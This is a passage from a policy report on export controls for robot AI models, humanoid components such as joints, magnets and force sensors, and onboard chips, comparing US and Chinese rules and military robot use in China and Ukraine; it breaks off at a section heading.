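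The next stage adapts the model to a particular robot. Robots differ in their joints and sensors, so GR00T N1 has small separate input and output modules for each type. A customer with a new robot trains a module for it, then adjusts more of the model using recordings of the tasks the robot will perform. This takes far less data and computing than the earlier stages, and an army could do it as easily as a warehouse company.

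On the robot, the model takes in the latest images, the instruction and the joint positions, and produces a short sequence of movements. GR00T N1 produces 16 movements at a time, which took about 64 milliseconds on an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The motor controllers carry out these movements while the model processes the next images. A robot with enough computing power on board needs no connection to its maker.

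A separate network often controls the legs. Developers train it in simulation by trial and error, and it may have fewer than a million parameters. For a reconnaissance robot, this small network could matter more than the large one, because the job is mostly walking.

### Moving a model to a different robot

If each model worked on only one robot, a government could control exports of the robot and ignore the model file. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model trained on recordings from a UR3, a six-joint robot arm, was used to run a seven-joint arm made by Flexiv. Average success across six tasks fell from 63.9% on the UR3 to 62.2% on the Flexiv arm, which did slightly better on one task. These percentages are consistent with thirty attempts per task, which would make the difference three successes out of 180.

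The transfer worked because the model specifies the gripper's position and orientation, so the joint angles can be calculated separately for each arm. But the two arms were similar and did the same tasks in the same scenes. A humanoid also has to balance, and may have fingers instead of a gripper. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that transfer is still difficult with current methods when the new robot differs greatly from those in the training data, especially between jointed hands and simpler grippers, or between fixed arms and mobile ones.

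A model trained on factory arms would control a humanoid poorly, but a model trained on a Chinese humanoid could probably run a similar American robot after some extra training. A government that blocks a robot's export may still let the model that controls it leave the country as a file, for use on a comparable robot from somewhere else.

### Counting operations

The United States planned to define controlled models by the amount of computing used to train them. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with public weights and had an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the government announced that month that it would withdraw the rule.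 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule in November 2026 and notes that the bureau never enforced it.

A robot model would have been far below the line. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text, image or movement that the model processes in training. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens,

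C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²² operations.

That is some 5,500 times below 10²⁶. To reach the line, a model of this size would need more than 5,500 trillion tokens.

NVIDIA's own figures lead to a similar estimate. The company used about 50,000 hours of computing on H100 chips to train GR00T N1. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format normally used for such training, so the total was at most about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1/550 of the threshold.

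Lowering the threshold would not help much. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a threshold of 10²² would cover it and many other ordinary text models. The small network that controls a robot's legs would still be exempt. A government could apply a low threshold to robot models alone, but it would then have to define a robot model, and which models needed a license would depend mostly on that definition.

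The 10²⁶ threshold could matter only if a developer built a robot model on top of one of the largest chatbots, because officials might then count the chatbot's training as well. The developer could avoid this by starting from a smaller model, and may want to anyway because the model has to run quickly on a robot.

### Capability, design and data

A capability test is closer to what governments care about. For instance, officials could control any model that lets a robot cross rubble with a 20 kg load, even if training it took little computing. But a model's score depends on the task, the robot, the room and the objects in it. In the arm experiment, the same model on the same UR3 succeeded in 80% of attempts on one task and 37% on another. Machine-tool makers can measure precision under an international standard, but a capability test for robot models would need a standard robot and a standard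 rubble course. Even then, a buyer could raise the score after export by training the model on a few hundred more recordings.

The "specially designed" test requires no measurement. The United States already uses it in 2D991, the weak entry for software specially designed for robots that react to sensor feedback. The test works well for the leg network, which developers usually train for one robot, but badly for a general model trained on a dozen kinds of robot, because the developer can truthfully say that it designed the model for none of them in particular. The test will cover less robot software as general models replace specialised ones.

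A government could also base controls on training data, for example by covering models trained on recordings of soldiers' tasks, such as clearing rooms or handling ammunition. China has proposed a test of this kind for chatbots and similar systems. Its October 2026 draft on AI exports would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after being trained on the country's "core data", according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Chinese law defines core data as data that bears on national security and other vital state interests.

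A developer knows what data it used and can keep records, so an honest exporter could apply this test fairly easily. But an inspector with only the finished weights could not reliably check the answer. The test would also miss the most likely military route, in which an army buys a civilian model and trains it further on its own recordings. It makes more sense as a way to stop a model from leaking secrets in its training data.

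None of these definitions covers the useful models without also restricting ordinary trade. A capability test would come closest if somebody built a reliable one. For now, "specially designed" is the most practical definition for models made openly for military customers, because contracts and training records would help show their purpose.

### The exemption for published software

Even a good definition would not apply to most of the robot models that researchers use, because the US export regulations exclude software and technology that the owner has published. Published means made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting on an open website counts. An American company could therefore release a model to everyone without a licence, even if it would need one to email the same model to a single foreign customer. Sanctions might still restrict its dealings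 with some users.

The rule has sensible origins, because universities could hardly function if every public lecture or paper needed a licence. But it gives a company that is unsure whether an export needs a licence a reason to publish more. It may also discourage limited releases. If a laboratory gives a model only to researchers whose identity it has checked, the model is probably not "published", so the laboratory has to classify it. This would be a small burden for most robot models, since they would probably fall under 2D991 or outside the list.

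Developers in both countries have already published robot models with open weights:

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Weights public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford University and partners | United States | 7 billion | 2024 |
| RDT-1B | Tsinghua University | China | 1.2 billion | 2024 |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | United States | 3.3 billion | 2025 |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | United States | 2.2 billion | 2025 |
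| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | United States and France | 0.45 billion | 2025 |

The Chinese robot makers Unitree and AgiBot have also released open models, and several developers in the table have published newer ones. Perlo and colleagues expected open resources from Physical Intelligence and Unitree to speed up progress in the field. If either Washington or Beijing required licences for its country's robot models, foreign users would keep the copies they have and could get later models from the other country.

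US export controls generally exempt published files, but they still cover some encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. Such files keep circulating anyway. Covering published robot models in the same way would let prosecutors punish an American developer who published one, but it would not remove the existing copies.

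Licensing model weights might also violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had objected to needing a licence to publish encryption source code, but the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and the government loosened its rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. The free-speech claim seems weaker for weights than for source code, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights.

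Governments have more power over a model that stays on its developer's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. The order raised the question of whether using a model on somebody else's server counts as an export.

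It was a blunt measure, but it took effect at once because every request went through one company. The same kind of order could stop a robot that ran its model from the maker's cloud, but a robot with the model installed on board would keep working, as would one with published weights. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power may be one for the largest chatbots, but it is a poor one for robots, because a hundred H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could train the 3-billion-parameter example in about five days.

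### China's software and know-how entries

China has gone further than the United States by writing entries for robot software. Entry 2D905 in Announcement No. 63 covers four kinds of software specially designed for legged robots:

- robot operating systems;
- virtual simulation systems;
- platforms that divide work between the cloud, local computers and the robot;
- data-collection and model-training systems.

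The companion entry for know-how, 2E905, has ten items. They cover the design of arms, dexterous hands, smart flexible joints and sensors that combine several types of input. They also cover methods for merging sensor data, controlling movement and tasks, making decisions about tasks, interacting with people, navigating, and coordinating groups of robots. None has a performance threshold, so know-how for a toy robot dog's hand or navigation could need a licence, just as know-how for the best humanoid could.

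The Chinese phrase for the robots is 所有类型的腿式机器人, "all types of legged robots". Stan takes it to mean any type of legged robot, which is much more likely than the very literal reading. Read that way, the phrase could mean software designed to work on every type at once, which would cover almost nothing.

Neither entry mentions finished models or their weights. The model-training system in 2D905.d is the equipment and code that produce a model, so that entry does not obviously cover the weights. They could still fall under 2E905, because a network that controls walking contains a working method for controlling movement, and the Export Control Law extends controlled items to related technical documents and other data. If that reading is right, an exporter would be wise to seek a licence for a network made to control a robot dog's legs. A general model trained mostly on fixed arms and wheeled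 robots is probably outside both entries, because it was not specially designed for legged robots. A model like GR00T N1, which was made for humanoids but also learned from other robots, falls between these cases, so a Chinese developer with a similar model should ask the ministry whether it needs a licence.

Installed software causes another problem. Unitree's H2 humanoid needs no hardware licence, but it presumably runs an operating system made for a legged robot, and 2D905.a covers such systems. The announcement does not exempt software already installed on an exempt machine. If the ministry applied the entry literally, it would cancel most of the benefit of the two-legged exclusion. It will more likely treat installed software as part of the robot. Updates would still be an open question, because the maker sends them separately after the sale.

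A note exempts know-how for controlling movement and tasks if it is for basic research. The exemption does not cover the other nine items or any of the software, so a Chinese university could share a walking method with a foreign laboratory more safely than it could share a simulator or the design of a robot hand. The note does not define basic research, and a walking method could go from a doctoral project to part of a start-up's product within months.

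Enforcement will be hard whatever the control list entries cover. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick or downloads in minutes. Customs officers can hold a crate with a doubtful declaration, but a download doesn't pass through customs. Officials would have to rely on companies to apply for licences, then look for violations in contracts, server records and emails. This could work against an established manufacturer that sells a training platform to a foreign partner, because the deal leaves invoices and the company has a business to lose. It would be much less effective against an engineer who copies a file before changing jobs.

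Public releases fit the licensing procedure worst, because an ordinary application has to identify the end user and a public upload has no particular one. Chinese rules generally exempt software that is already public, but that does not settle whether the first upload to a foreign website needs a licence. Announcement No. 63 does not address this question, so a company that plans to publish a walking model after 29 December has reason to ask first.

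### The October draft and the ABB sale

China's proposed controls on other AI models deal with publication directly. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 of them as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, software agents, computing clusters and information processing. This catalogue is separate from the dual-use list that contains the robot entries. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

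For large models, the draft's tests include 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Today's robot models are far below the first two thresholds. OpenVLA, the largest in the table above, would have to be nearly 300 times bigger to meet the size test. The ranking test is less predictable because the draft does not specify which assessments count. One advantage it has over a fixed threshold is that a model would drop out of the controls once enough rivals overtook it.

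Technology that developers have already made public would be outside the controls. A new open-source release would get an automatic licence, in a process that Xinhua quotes the commerce ministry as calling close to "即报即出", or export as soon as you file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open-source releases could have automatic permission. The ministry would learn who was publishing what without making them wait. It could do the same for robot models, which would remove much of the uncertainty about 2D905 and 2E905.

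The draft would also require an export licence to transfer a restricted model abroad, but not to let customers there use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The ministry excludes lightweight versions that run on a local device, which sounds like the model in a robot, although it was talking about large models in general. The draft doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies either. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. The robot rule similarly controls know-how more tightly than finished humanoids.

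The catalogue is still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register some transfers of the listed technologies before selling the rights abroad, licensing them for foreign use or passing control of the owner to a foreign party. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price on the registration form. They must also register deals that were already under way on that date.

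A change of ownership can move know-how abroad without anyone sending a file. On 5 November the Swiss engineering company ABB said China had prohibited the Japanese investment company SoftBank from buying ABB's robotics business in China. That business is part of a $5.375 billion sale, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities planned to block the entire sale, according to EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). ABB said the companies were still in discussions.

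Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026) reports that China blocked the deal out of concern that data could leave the country. If so, the case is relevant to robot models, because developers need records of robots at work to train them. But the data could equally be customers' production records, which factories want to keep secret for commercial reasons. Either way, China did not need a control number or a definition of a robot model to stop the transfer. Blocking a sale is much cruder than licensing, and it works only when a company with operations in the country is for sale.

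### Open research and graded access

Licensing would be easier if robotics were less open, and some researchers think the field should be slightly less open for other reasons. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, a programme director at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, make this case in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026).

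Righetti and Boulanin give several examples of military groups using free civilian software. The US military has its own version of ROS, the open software that many robots run on. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones around Betaflight, a free flight controller. The Islamic State has combined commercial drones with open-source control software for about a decade. Righetti and Boulanin expect general robot models to be even easier to misuse, because they work on many robot bodies and need less engineering. They add that military use is not always misuse, and the Ukrainian example supports this, since the software helped a country defend itself.

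They do not conclude that researchers should stop publishing. Open papers and code let small laboratories take part, let others check results and help the field move faster. They think indiscriminate closure would be "a very damaging response", and they warn that companies and governments could use safety rules as an excuse to close their research. Access to a robot's software also makes it easier for outsiders to look for flaws, which can improve security, but it helps attackers find them too.

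Under one proposal, researchers would choose from a range of options between fully open and fully closed release. A laboratory could publish a paper but leave out a few details, release a weaker version of a model, or release it in stages and watch for misuse. For a riskier project, it could ask users to prove their identity and state their intended use, as companies that make synthetic DNA already do. Work in the highest risk class would be barred from the main journals and software sites. Licence terms could forbid weapons use, so that the developer could cut off updates or sue if a user broke them.

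Deciding which work is risky is hard. Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two scores. A walking network for a robot dog might score 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving 6. The example grid in their paper labels 6 as high risk, but its caption puts 6 in both the medium and the high band. This small slip leaves the walking network's rating unclear, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about the scores as well. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the judgement is partly subjective and want groups of people with different views to make it.

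Their plan relies on voluntary cooperation, so a researcher who disagrees can upload the model anyway. Voluntary cooperation is also the plan's main advantage over licensing, because a journal or software site can apply the same policy to authors in Beijing and Boston, which no export authority can do. Identity checks would also come before the first release, after which no one can choose who gets the weights. They would do nothing about the models in the table, so their value depends on how much better the next models are.

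## Would it be easier to control parts than whole robots?

A gearbox has to pass through customs, unlike a model file. Some of the parts in a humanoid come from only a few factories, so a government could restrict humanoids by controlling those parts, without having to define a humanoid or a robot model. But the same parts, or very similar ones, also go into cars, factory machines and surgical robots.

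### What the parts cost and who makes them

The parts for one humanoid typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026). Actuators, the devices that produce movement, account for 40–60% of that cost, sensors for 10–20%, computers and control electronics for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each.

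The percentages in the table are rough shares of world capacity or sales. They come from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* and from Humanoid.guide (2026), a website about the industry.

| Part | Main producers | Capable makers | How easily a robot maker can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete joint modules | China (55%) | Several, and many robot makers build their own | Fairly easily, at a higher price |
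| Strain-wave gearboxes | Japan (about 50%), China (42%) | Few | Slowly, because testing takes a long time |
| Precision screws | Germany, Japan, Sweden | Few | With difficulty, unless the design avoids them |
| Rare-earth magnets | China (90%) | Few outside China | With difficulty |
| Position sensors | China (40%), Japan (30%), Germany (15%) | Many, but fewer at the required quality | After some testing |
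| Six-axis force sensors | United States, Europe | Few | With difficulty |
| Touch sensors for hands | United States, China | Many small firms | By redesigning the hand |
| Batteries | China, South Korea, Japan | Many | Easily |
| Onboard computer | United States | Few | By rewriting and testing software |

The gearboxes are scarce because they are hard to make. In a strain-wave gearbox, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and bends it, so the cup's outer teeth creep around inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. This gives a small, light joint a lot of force with almost no play, but making the gearbox requires special tooling and very precise measurement. The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive has about half the market, and Chinese makers such as Leaderdrive are catching up and charge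 less.

Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, in which threaded rollers around a shaft turn a motor's rotation into a strong push. McKinsey expects these to be one of the worst bottlenecks. China has a similar weakness in ball screws. Perlo and colleagues report that Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90% of the ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. However, a maker can avoid the screws by using rotary joints instead, as Unitree mostly does in its humanoids.

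Each major producer has something it could refuse to sell. A Chinese ranking cited by Perlo and colleagues gives Japan an A for key components such as motors, gearboxes, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States gets an A for computing and robot hands. The Jamestown Foundation also puts US firms ahead in touch sensors, although several Chinese companies now make advanced ones.

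The weakness in mechanical parts already affects American robot makers. Matic, which assembles robots in California, has trouble finding American motors, sensors and power supplies at a reasonable price, according to Huxiu's *从FCC限制到白宫公告* (2026). Lightberry, which sells a robot based on Unitree's G1 humanoid, promised to replace the robot's sensors, computer and software to get approval under the US import restriction. This suggests that it will keep the Chinese joints.

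### China's joint entry

China's new rule for legged robots includes an entry for integrated joints, 2B905.b. According to the text of Announcement No. 63 carried by Xinhua, a joint needs a licence if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its maximum torque, or turning force, is above 200 newton-metres (N·m), roughly what a 20 kg weight exerts at the end of a metre-long bar.
- Its maximum torque density, which is its torque divided by its mass, is above 100 N·m per kilogram.
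- Its maker specially designed it for a robot controlled under 2B905.a.

A 2.5 kg joint that produces 220 N·m passes the first condition but fails the second:

220 N·m ÷ 2.5 kg = 88 N·m/kg

The joint therefore needs no licence. At 220 N·m, a joint exceeds the torque-density limit only if it weighs less than 2.2 kg. The maker of a 2.1 kg version could avoid the control by adding 100 g of metal to the casing, which would have little effect on the robot.

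The humanoid makers Tesla and Unitree have published joint figures that allow a comparison. Tesla gave the torque and mass of its joints when it showed its Optimus prototype in 2022. Unitree advertises a maximum torque of 360 N·m and a maximum torque per kilogram of 189 N·m/kg for the joints of its H1, which implies a joint mass of about 1.9 kg if both figures describe the same joint.

| Joint | Maximum torque | Mass | Torque density | Above both limits? |
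|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 220 N·m | 2.5 kg | 88 N·m/kg | No |
| Tesla, medium rotary joint | 110 N·m | 1.62 kg | 68 N·m/kg | No |
| Tesla, large rotary joint | 180 N·m | 2.26 kg | 80 N·m/kg | No |
| Unitree H1, knee | 360 N·m | About 1.9 kg | 189 N·m/kg | Yes |

The limits separate powerful leg joints from ordinary ones reasonably well, but they only suit rotary joints. Tesla's prototype also had a 2.2 kg actuator that pushed in a straight line with 8,000 newtons. On a 5 cm lever, it would turn a knee with 8,000 × 0.05 = 400 N·m. The actuator has no torque rating on its own, so an exporter could argue that the entry does not cover it. The announcement also sets no time for which a joint must hold its maximum torque. Motors can produce much more torque for a second than for a minute because they heat up.

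The design condition matters more than either limit. Since 2B905.a excludes almost all two-legged robots, a joint designed for a humanoid is outside 2B905.b, however strong it is. The H1's knee is far above both limits and still needs no licence under this entry. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots, robot joints* (2026) relays Ars Technica's view that the joint control is the biggest warning sign for American companies. That overstates the risk from the hardware entry, because Optimus has two legs. The know-how entry is a more realistic worry, since it covers joint technology for every type of legged robot.

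Some joints could fit either a humanoid or a robot dog. Unitree also advertises 360 N·m for the joints of its B2 robot dog, which probably does need a licence. If the same joint went into both machines, officials would have to decide which one it was "specially designed" for, and the announcement does not define that phrase. Under the American version of the test, a part already in production for an uncontrolled robot is generally exempt, so a maker could put each new joint into a humanoid first. A foreign buyer could also order joints as humanoid knees and use them to build robot dogs.

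The remaining controls mainly cover strong joints made only for industrial robot dogs. A power company abroad that needs a new knee for an inspection robot may have to wait nine weeks for a licence, while a foreign humanoid maker can order hundreds of stronger joints without a licence. If customs officers apply the near-miss rule to humanoid joints, exporters will still have to declare the joints' figures, which will leave a record.

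A control on finished joints is also limited because humanoid makers can build their own. McKinsey found that most design their own actuators because they can't buy suitable ones. Tesla uses custom motors and gearboxes, and Agility had to modify standard motors heavily for Digit. These companies can buy the motor, gearbox, position sensor and driver separately, and 2B905.b covers only the module that combines them.

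### What magnet licensing did to Tesla

China had a strong hold on foreign humanoids through their magnets before it wrote any rule about robots. The motors in a humanoid's joints use magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron, which produce a lot of force for their weight. China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing some of them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at the high temperatures a joint motor reaches in its small sealed casing.

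That month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that the restriction had affected production of Optimus, and Tesla had to apply for a licence, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk told investors that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. This amounted to an end-use control on humanoids, applied through a part that accounts for a small fraction of the robot's price. It also shows that Chinese officials were willing to treat an American humanoid as a possible military product more than a year before they exempted two-legged robots from their own rule.

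It is unknown how much the licensing delayed Optimus. The robot was not yet in mass production, so a shortage would have slowed development and testing more than sales. Tesla also had a reason to blame a supplier for missed targets. The damage was clearer in the car industry, which uses far more magnets. Ford stopped work at its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough magnets.

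China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with the United States. The April licensing requirement stayed in force. In December 2025 the commerce ministry began giving some magnet exporters general licences, which make supply more predictable for established customers. The suspension date has now passed, so a humanoid maker planning its 2027 orders should check whether the wider rules also apply to its magnets.

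The episode also gave other countries a reason to make magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. New mines and magnet plants take years to reach full output, and China's share is still about 90%. In the meantime, a robot maker could use magnets without rare earths, but they are weaker, so the motors would have to be heavier and the battery would run down sooner.

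The April licensing rule covers magnets and magnetic materials, so a foreign company may also be able to avoid it by buying a finished motor or joint with the magnets already inside. That would benefit Chinese joint makers and make the buyer more dependent on them.

### The computer on board

The United States has its strongest position in chips. Most humanoid makers use ready-made AI computers, especially NVIDIA's Jetson modules, to process camera images and run the learned control model. The Chinese firms UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive the powerful Jetson Thor, according to Perlo and colleagues.

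US controls on AI chips were designed mainly for data centres. Entry 3A090 gives each chip a score that is roughly

S = R × b

where R is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number it works with. Under the version of the rule issued in 2023, a chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. Weaker chips could also need one, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres.

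*NVIDIA expands Jetson Thor lineup with T3000 and T2000 AI* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the new Jetson T3000 at 865 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, so its score is at most 865 × 4 = 3,460. An H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, scores about 15,800. The fastest Jetson's advertised 2,000 trillion operations per second would give it a score of 8,000, but NVIDIA's headline figures usually include the speed gained by skipping calculations involving zeros. The US formula does not count that gain, so the score is halved to about 4,000, which is under the limit.

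These rules therefore apply more to the computers that train robot models than to the ones that robots carry. Even for training, Washington has loosened some controls and tightened others. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed licensed sales of H200 chips to China, provided that the buyer screens its customers and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips. In November, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries (Wright, 2026). Neither measure is likely to hold back robot models for long, because these models need so little computing.

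A control on Jetson modules would affect Chinese robot makers more directly. US officials are considering one but have not decided which models it would cover, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). The article names no source, so the plan may be at an early stage. Business Standard had already reported proposals earlier in the year to extend export controls to inference chips, which run trained models, as part of a response to Chinese robotics.

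Chinese companies would have to revise their software, adapt their models and test everything again, possibly on slower chips. For a start-up with a few engineers, that could take most of a year. But some Chinese humanoids already work without NVIDIA chips. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* calls the Unitree G1 "entirely decoupled from American components". Unitree has also formed a partnership to use an NVIDIA Blackwell chip as a robot's brain, according to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots to protect US AI buildout*. Both can be true because the basic G1 walks with a modest computer, and Unitree offers an NVIDIA module to developers who want to run larger models. Export controls on Jetson would therefore restrict robots that handle unfamiliar objects more than robots that walk and film.

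NVIDIA's Jetson modules also run drones, factory cameras and medical scanners, so the licensing office would receive applications from many companies that have nothing to do with humanoids. NVIDIA would lose customers to Chinese chipmakers, and some of those customers would not return. The advantages of a chip control are that it has a clear threshold and a single dominant supplier, and that governments could require a location check on a chip, which they cannot do with a gearbox.

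### Small military orders and large factories

The best available figures on the cost of losing a Chinese supplier come from Morgan Stanley, by way of Ars Technica and Modern Robotics & A.I. The bank estimated that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 in 2025 from Chinese makers and about $58,000 on average from makers elsewhere, so a buyer cut off from China would pay about $36,000 more per robot.

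An army that wanted 20 humanoids would pay $720,000 more, which few armies would notice. A company that planned to build 100,000 humanoids a year would pay $3.6 billion more each year and might have to cancel the project. Parts controls are therefore much better at slowing a rival country's robot industry than at keeping a few robots away from its soldiers.

Parts may be scarce as well as expensive. Michael Perry of Persona AI, a Houston humanoid start-up, told Nikkei Asia in an article republished by KrASIA that makers were already competing for scarce actuators, ball screws and batteries. If China suddenly refused to sell parts, the shortage would get worse for everyone outside China. But an army with a small order and a large budget could outbid commercial customers, or buy finished robots and take them apart for their components.

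A shortage also encourages new suppliers. McKinsey explains that component makers have little reason to build production lines for humanoids while orders are small and unpredictable. A manufacturer that fears losing its Chinese supplier has a reason to sign a long contract with a new one, which gives that supplier the orders it needs. One large maker of car parts signed three partnerships for humanoid actuators in five months, and Bosch has agreed to supply parts and produce motors for the German firm Neura Robotics. These deals had commercial motives, but they show how quickly companies in related industries can enter the market.

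Chinese firms have responded to their own dependence in the same way. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission in February that China still relied on foreign suppliers for torque sensors and high-performance AI chips, among other robot components. China now has several makers of advanced force and touch sensors, and its gearbox makers already sell almost as many strain-wave units as Japan's.

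Six-axis force sensors are probably the best remaining candidate for a narrow control on parts. They measure pushes and twists in every direction, which helps a robot handle delicate objects. A few specialist firms make them, including ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark, and carmakers do not need many for their vehicles. A control on these sensors would therefore harm other industries less than a control on magnets or motors. It might make robots worse at bomb disposal, which requires a careful touch. But factories and surgical-robot makers use the sensors too. A robot can also estimate some forces from the current in its motors, and one that only patrols and films hardly needs a force sensor.

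## Can controls target military buyers instead of machines?

A government could control who buys ordinary robots and parts instead of controlling the products themselves. Under such an end-use control, an army would need a licence to order twenty humanoids, but a warehouse company would not. The approach makes sense only if armies want these robots and sellers can recognise military orders.

### Exercises, trials and combat

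China's army has repeatedly shown off armed robot dogs in exercises and films, but not in battle. In May 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV showed Unitree's B1 robot dogs in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Sun (2026) writes in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that they carried assault rifles. In April 2025 the army released a film of a smaller Unitree Go2 firing an automatic rifle with Unitree's logo visible, according to the investigative firm Kharon. Public tenders suggest that Chinese military bodies have also sought robot-dog services from companies including Unitree, according to *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), written for a Washington think tank that wants tougher policies on China.

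The army also has a purpose-built machine, the Robot Wolf, which the state broadcaster CCTV showed in urban drills in March 2026. It can carry grenade launchers and small missiles, and it aims by itself, but a person decides whether to fire. According to RUSI, a British defence institute, a state-linked Chinese firm offered a similar machine for export in Riyadh in February 2026, a robot dog with four anti-tank missiles. Governments can control such machines as weapons, but commercial robots that armies adapt are harder to control.

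Some commercial robot dogs have reached the front in Ukraine. In August 2024 a Ukrainian brigade was testing a scouting robot near Toretsk that looked like a Go2, according to the defence publisher Janes. That month NV's *Ukraine deploys over 30 British robot dogs in Donbas combat* (2024) cited a German report that Ukraine was using more than 30 robot dogs from a British company, Brit Alliance, at 4,000 to 8,000 euros each. They carried supplies and scouted with a thermal camera. The brigade also wanted to turn them into self-destructing weapons, but Kyiv Post describes this as still in development. The same article puts the dog's speed at just over 14 km/h, well below the 20 km/h threshold in China's new rule.

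Humanoids have not gone beyond trials. In 2026 the US start-up Foundation Future Industries sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for tests in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the robots had short battery life and poor protection against damp and dust, and could not carry heavy loads. The tests also showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints and must be able to get up after a fall.

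Foundation says its next model, the MK2, can carry 91 kg and keeps out rain and dust. It plans to begin early production at the start of 2027 and thinks humanoids could reach the battlefield that year, according to Euronews' *Гуманоидные роботы могут выйти на поле боя уже в 2027* (2026). The 2027 date may be optimistic, since the company was so short of cash in October that it paid its staff late.

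### Wheels and tracks

Ukraine's ground robots, mostly simple vehicles on wheels or tracks, carried out 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). One brigade used them to move more than 200 tonnes of supplies in a month, which the Lowy Institute compares to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kg each. A single vehicle made 18 trips in a month, moving for almost five hours on each.

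Some of these vehicles also fight. DroneXL (2026) describes one that ambushed a Russian armoured personnel carrier with a machine gun and another that held a defensive position for weeks. Human operators still decide when to fire.

Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and mass production to favour the simpler machines. A tracked vehicle is also less likely to fall over than a humanoid and can carry a heavy battery without strong legs. Legs are better for stairs and rubble, and hands are better for doors and tools made for people. But an army that cannot get humanoids can already use cheap vehicles for most supply work and small drones for most scouting. For now, even a control on humanoids that worked perfectly would deny it little. That could change if the next humanoids last longer and can get up by themselves after a fall.

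### What a seller has to know

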